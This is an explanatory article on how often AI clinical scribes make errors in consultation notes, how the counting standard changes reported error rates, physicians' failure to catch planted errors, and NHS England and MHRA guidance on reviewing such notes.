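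Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's work without knowing which candidates it had accepted. Fox confirmed 20 of 21 verified errors, and a clinician from outside the study confirmed all 12 others. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. The panel may have been stricter than a clinician would be, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a checker shows them. Together, the two clinicians dismissed only one of 46 items, so we can't tell from their reviews which explanation is right.

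### What the scribes got wrong

The table shows five of the largest groups of errors, and one small group that didn't fit any category in the researchers' scheme:

| Error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | The patient answers a question about allergies, but the note leaves out the answer and records a new prescription |
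| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | The patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor suspects gastroenteritis, but the note contains only the advice |
| Invented date | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026, a date counted back from the day the researchers ran the test |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | 13 | 10 | On a telephone call, the doctor says they can't examine the patient, but the note has a physical examination section describing a rash |
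| Retracted treatment | 11 | 2 | 1 | The note records a splint that the doctor had decided against |

Some of these errors could do serious harm. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Another doctor might then withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another note, it changed "up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day" to 500 mg four times a day, half the intended maximum dose.

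The last two groups in the table would be hard for a checker that only looks for matching words. In the splint case, the doctor proposed a thumb spica, which holds the thumb still, then immediately corrected himself to a wrist brace. Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied". The words "thumb spica" are in the transcript, so concept matching would find support for them. Similarly, a patient's description of a rash over the telephone contains many of the words a doctor would use after examining it. The error is recording the patient's account as the doctor's observation.

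All the missing diagnoses came from Scribe A and occurred in both of its note templates, so its format may be the cause. Notes from all three products contained invented identities and medication errors.

### The same errors under a different instruction

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what the researchers told the panel to count. They instructed the panel to reject a candidate when in doubt or if the note was at all defensible, for example as a paraphrase, a reasonable inference or a clinically unimportant difference.

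To measure the effect of this standard, Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again under a lenient instruction. This time it was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, its settings and the evidence were the same. The researchers had also saved each model's original votes, which allowed them to compare four reviews of the same candidates:

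| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted as errors | Notes with at least one error | Omissions as a share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of notes with an error from 27.8% to 96.5%. The lenient review kept every error the panel had accepted and added 889 more. Many concerned the form of the note. For example, the panel had accepted 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%.

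The lower figure is the better guide to how often a scribe makes an error that is hard to defend, and the higher one is closer to how often a careful colleague would want to change something, but neither is the true error rate. The number of notes flagged also depends on the model, since GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many as Claude under the same strict instruction.

A hospital therefore can't choose a scribe by comparing vendors' published error rates unless it knows how each vendor counted errors. One vendor that Fox and colleagues cite reports capturing 90.2% of the relevant information, but counts a missing item as a defect only if it is major or critical. Even when a single team compares products, the result can depend on how strict its standard is. The share of candidates accepted for the worst product was 4.5 times that for the best under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times under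 the lenient one, which also reversed the ranking of Scribes B and C.

The standard may also explain why published studies disagree about omissions. Omissions made up only 23.1% of the census errors, but 86.3% of the errors in a test of ChatGPT-4 by Kernberg and colleagues (2024). The strict panel accepted 24.6% of the candidate inventions but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions, because arguing that the missing fact didn't matter is often enough to reject an omission. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

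Still, the share of errors that are omissions varies by product. When Biro and colleagues (2025) had the same reviewers assess two commercial scribes, omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's.

### Errors per sentence and errors per note

The study by Asgari and colleagues, in which doctors compared notes with transcripts sentence by sentence, seems to give much lower rates. They used an annotation platform called CREOLA and found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. The doctors also graded each error as major or minor. TORTUS, the researchers' company, gives these counts for 450 notes written by GPT-4 in early 2024:

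| | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 note sentences | 191 | 84 (44%) |
| Omission | 49,590 transcript sentences | 1,712 | 286 (16.7%) |

The 1.47% is a share of sentences, and the share of notes with a hallucination could be much higher. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so the 191 hallucinated sentences could have been spread across as many as 42% of notes. The share would be lower if some notes contained several. A rate per sentence is useful for tracking improvements in a scribe, but the rate per note is more relevant to a doctor, who signs whole notes.

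TORTUS emphasises that hallucinations are riskier than omissions, and a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The gap may be smaller if omissions are counted by fact rather than by sentence, because a patient can take several sentences to describe one symptom.

Physicians who used a scribe with real patients also reported more omissions than hallucinations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in summer 2024. The 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with the scribe and rated 356 of the drafts. They scored the severity of each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk if uncorrected).

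| Error | Notes affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination: something nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion: something discussed but recorded inaccurately or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias: wording or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Taylor's team used a narrower definition of "hallucination" than Asgari and colleagues. About 30% of CREOLA's hallucinations were negation errors, such as a note recording chest pain as present when the patient had denied it. The Davis physicians would probably have called that an accidental inclusion, since the patient and doctor had discussed chest pain.

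Nineteen of the 356 drafts, or 5.3%, had an error rated 4 or 5. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which wasn't part of the plan. Another left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error this serious before anyone edited them.

The physicians judged the drafts a median of four hours after the visit, without comparing them with a transcript, so they could report only errors they noticed and remembered. The reported error rates are therefore probably too low. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, who work for a scribe vendor. In that study, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians probably missed some errors, although some of the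 reviewer's extra flags may have been wrong.

In the Davis pilot, 18% of notes had an omission, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found in their three scribes. The similarity doesn't validate either figure, because one comes from physicians' memories and the other from a strict panel of LLMs.

None of these rates shows whether patients would be safer if doctors wrote the notes themselves. In one vendor's comparison (Palm and colleagues, 2025), reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits. Fox and colleagues didn't test any notes written by clinicians.

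### Requirements for clinicians in England

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published in March 2026, makes staff who use a scribe responsible for catching its errors. They must check its notes and letters before adding anything to the patient's record. The guidance for professionals requires them to do this every time they use the scribe, soon enough after the consultation for the review to be meaningful, and to correct any inaccuracy before it enters the record.

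Hospitals have duties as well. NHS England's guidance, updated on 29 July 2026, tells organisations to carry out ongoing audits of their clinical documentation and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also advises them to find out what evidence the supplier has on error and omission rates. However, the guidance doesn't specify how to count these errors, and Fox and colleagues' results show how much a supplier's choice of method could change the reported rates.

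The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, published its own guidance on the same day. According to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only summarises a conversation for a clinician to review, and correct if needed, is not a medical device, because summarising has no medical purpose. A product that suggests diagnoses is a medical device even if a clinician reviews the suggestions.

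This departed from earlier NHS rules, which required suppliers on the national register to hold a basic medical device registration, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. Doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* object that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

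In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA also tell hospital boards to consider **automation bias**, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. The letter doesn't require an automated checker.

### Notes that physicians left unedited

In the Davis pilot, the vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the scribe had written them.

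Physicians may have read the notes they didn't edit. In the separate sample that physicians rated, 68% of the drafts had no error above negligible severity, so a careful reader could leave many notes unchanged. Taylor's team had no data on how long physicians spent reading and didn't match the edits to the errors, so we can't tell from the 14.9% how many errors reached the record.

A high edit rate isn't proof of careful checking either. The ear, nose and throat doctors gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet their median edit rate in the vendor's data was 34.4%, the highest of any specialty. They may have been changing the style. In family practice, where some drafts scored less than half the maximum, the median was 8.3%. A hospital that monitors only edit rates could therefore mistake wording preferences for a safety problem, or miss a real one.

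### Planted errors in messages to patients

To find out how many errors physicians catch, someone has to know where the errors are. Biro and colleagues planted them in a second 2025 study, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts. Four of these contained a significant error:

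- a typing error in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%). Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty message unedited.

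The other physicians who missed an error edited the message but left the error in. At least four physicians did this for each faulty draft, because at least 13 missed the error and at most nine sent the message unedited. This is another reason not to treat editing as a sign that someone has found the error.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less watchful. If so, the errors that a more accurate scribe still makes could be harder to catch. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at an MHRA workshop raised the same concern.

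This was a small simulation with invented patients, and physicians may take more care with their own patients. In live hospital trials covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The planted errors also differ from many scribe errors. A physician can recognise the signs of a blood clot from the patient's message, but has to remember the consultation or check the recording to notice that a note has left out an allergy.

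### Flags and false alarms

A checker could help by showing the clinician where to look. Without one, the clinician can concentrate on the parts of the note where scribes often go wrong. Fox and colleagues recommend checking allergies and doses, any physical examination, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans that the note records as already carried out. The best places to look may depend on the type of error, since different types tended to appear in different parts of the summary in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*.

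A flag should include the evidence so that the clinician can verify it quickly. For the invented aspirin allergy, it could put the note's statement beside the doctor's question and the inaudible answer. An omission is harder to show, because the clinician has to know that the fact isn't anywhere in the note. When Fox reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, most of the items showed only part of the note. Fox couldn't decide on two of them, and in both cases the panel had concluded that the fact appeared elsewhere. A useful flag for an omission would quote the transcript and list any related passages in the note.

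The number of flags also affects whether a clinician can read them all. On the 115 notes that Claude reviewed twice, the strict panel accepted an average of 1.2 errors per note, and the lenient review accepted 8.9. A GP who sees 25 patients a day would get 30 flags at the strict rate and more than 220 at the lenient rate. Most of the 220 might be fair criticisms, but few GPs would have time to read them all, and they could overlook a flag for a missing allergy among complaints about headings.

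Clinicians also disagree about which flags are correct. In another 2026 study led by Bergman, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

There is little direct evidence on how false alarms affect how clinicians read scribe notes. Researchers in related fields warn that people start to ignore alerts that are often wrong, but none of the scribe studies here measured this effect. Fox and colleagues also did not test which of the census errors a signing clinician would catch, and they call that test the obvious next step.

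If a checker rarely raises false alarms, clinicians may instead assume that an unflagged note is safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At the rates it reached on OmissionBench, Fox and colleagues' pipeline would leave 951 notes unflagged, and about 75 of those would still have an omission. That is 7.9%, compared with 10% before the check, so a clinician would have almost as much reason to read an unflagged note carefully as without the checker.
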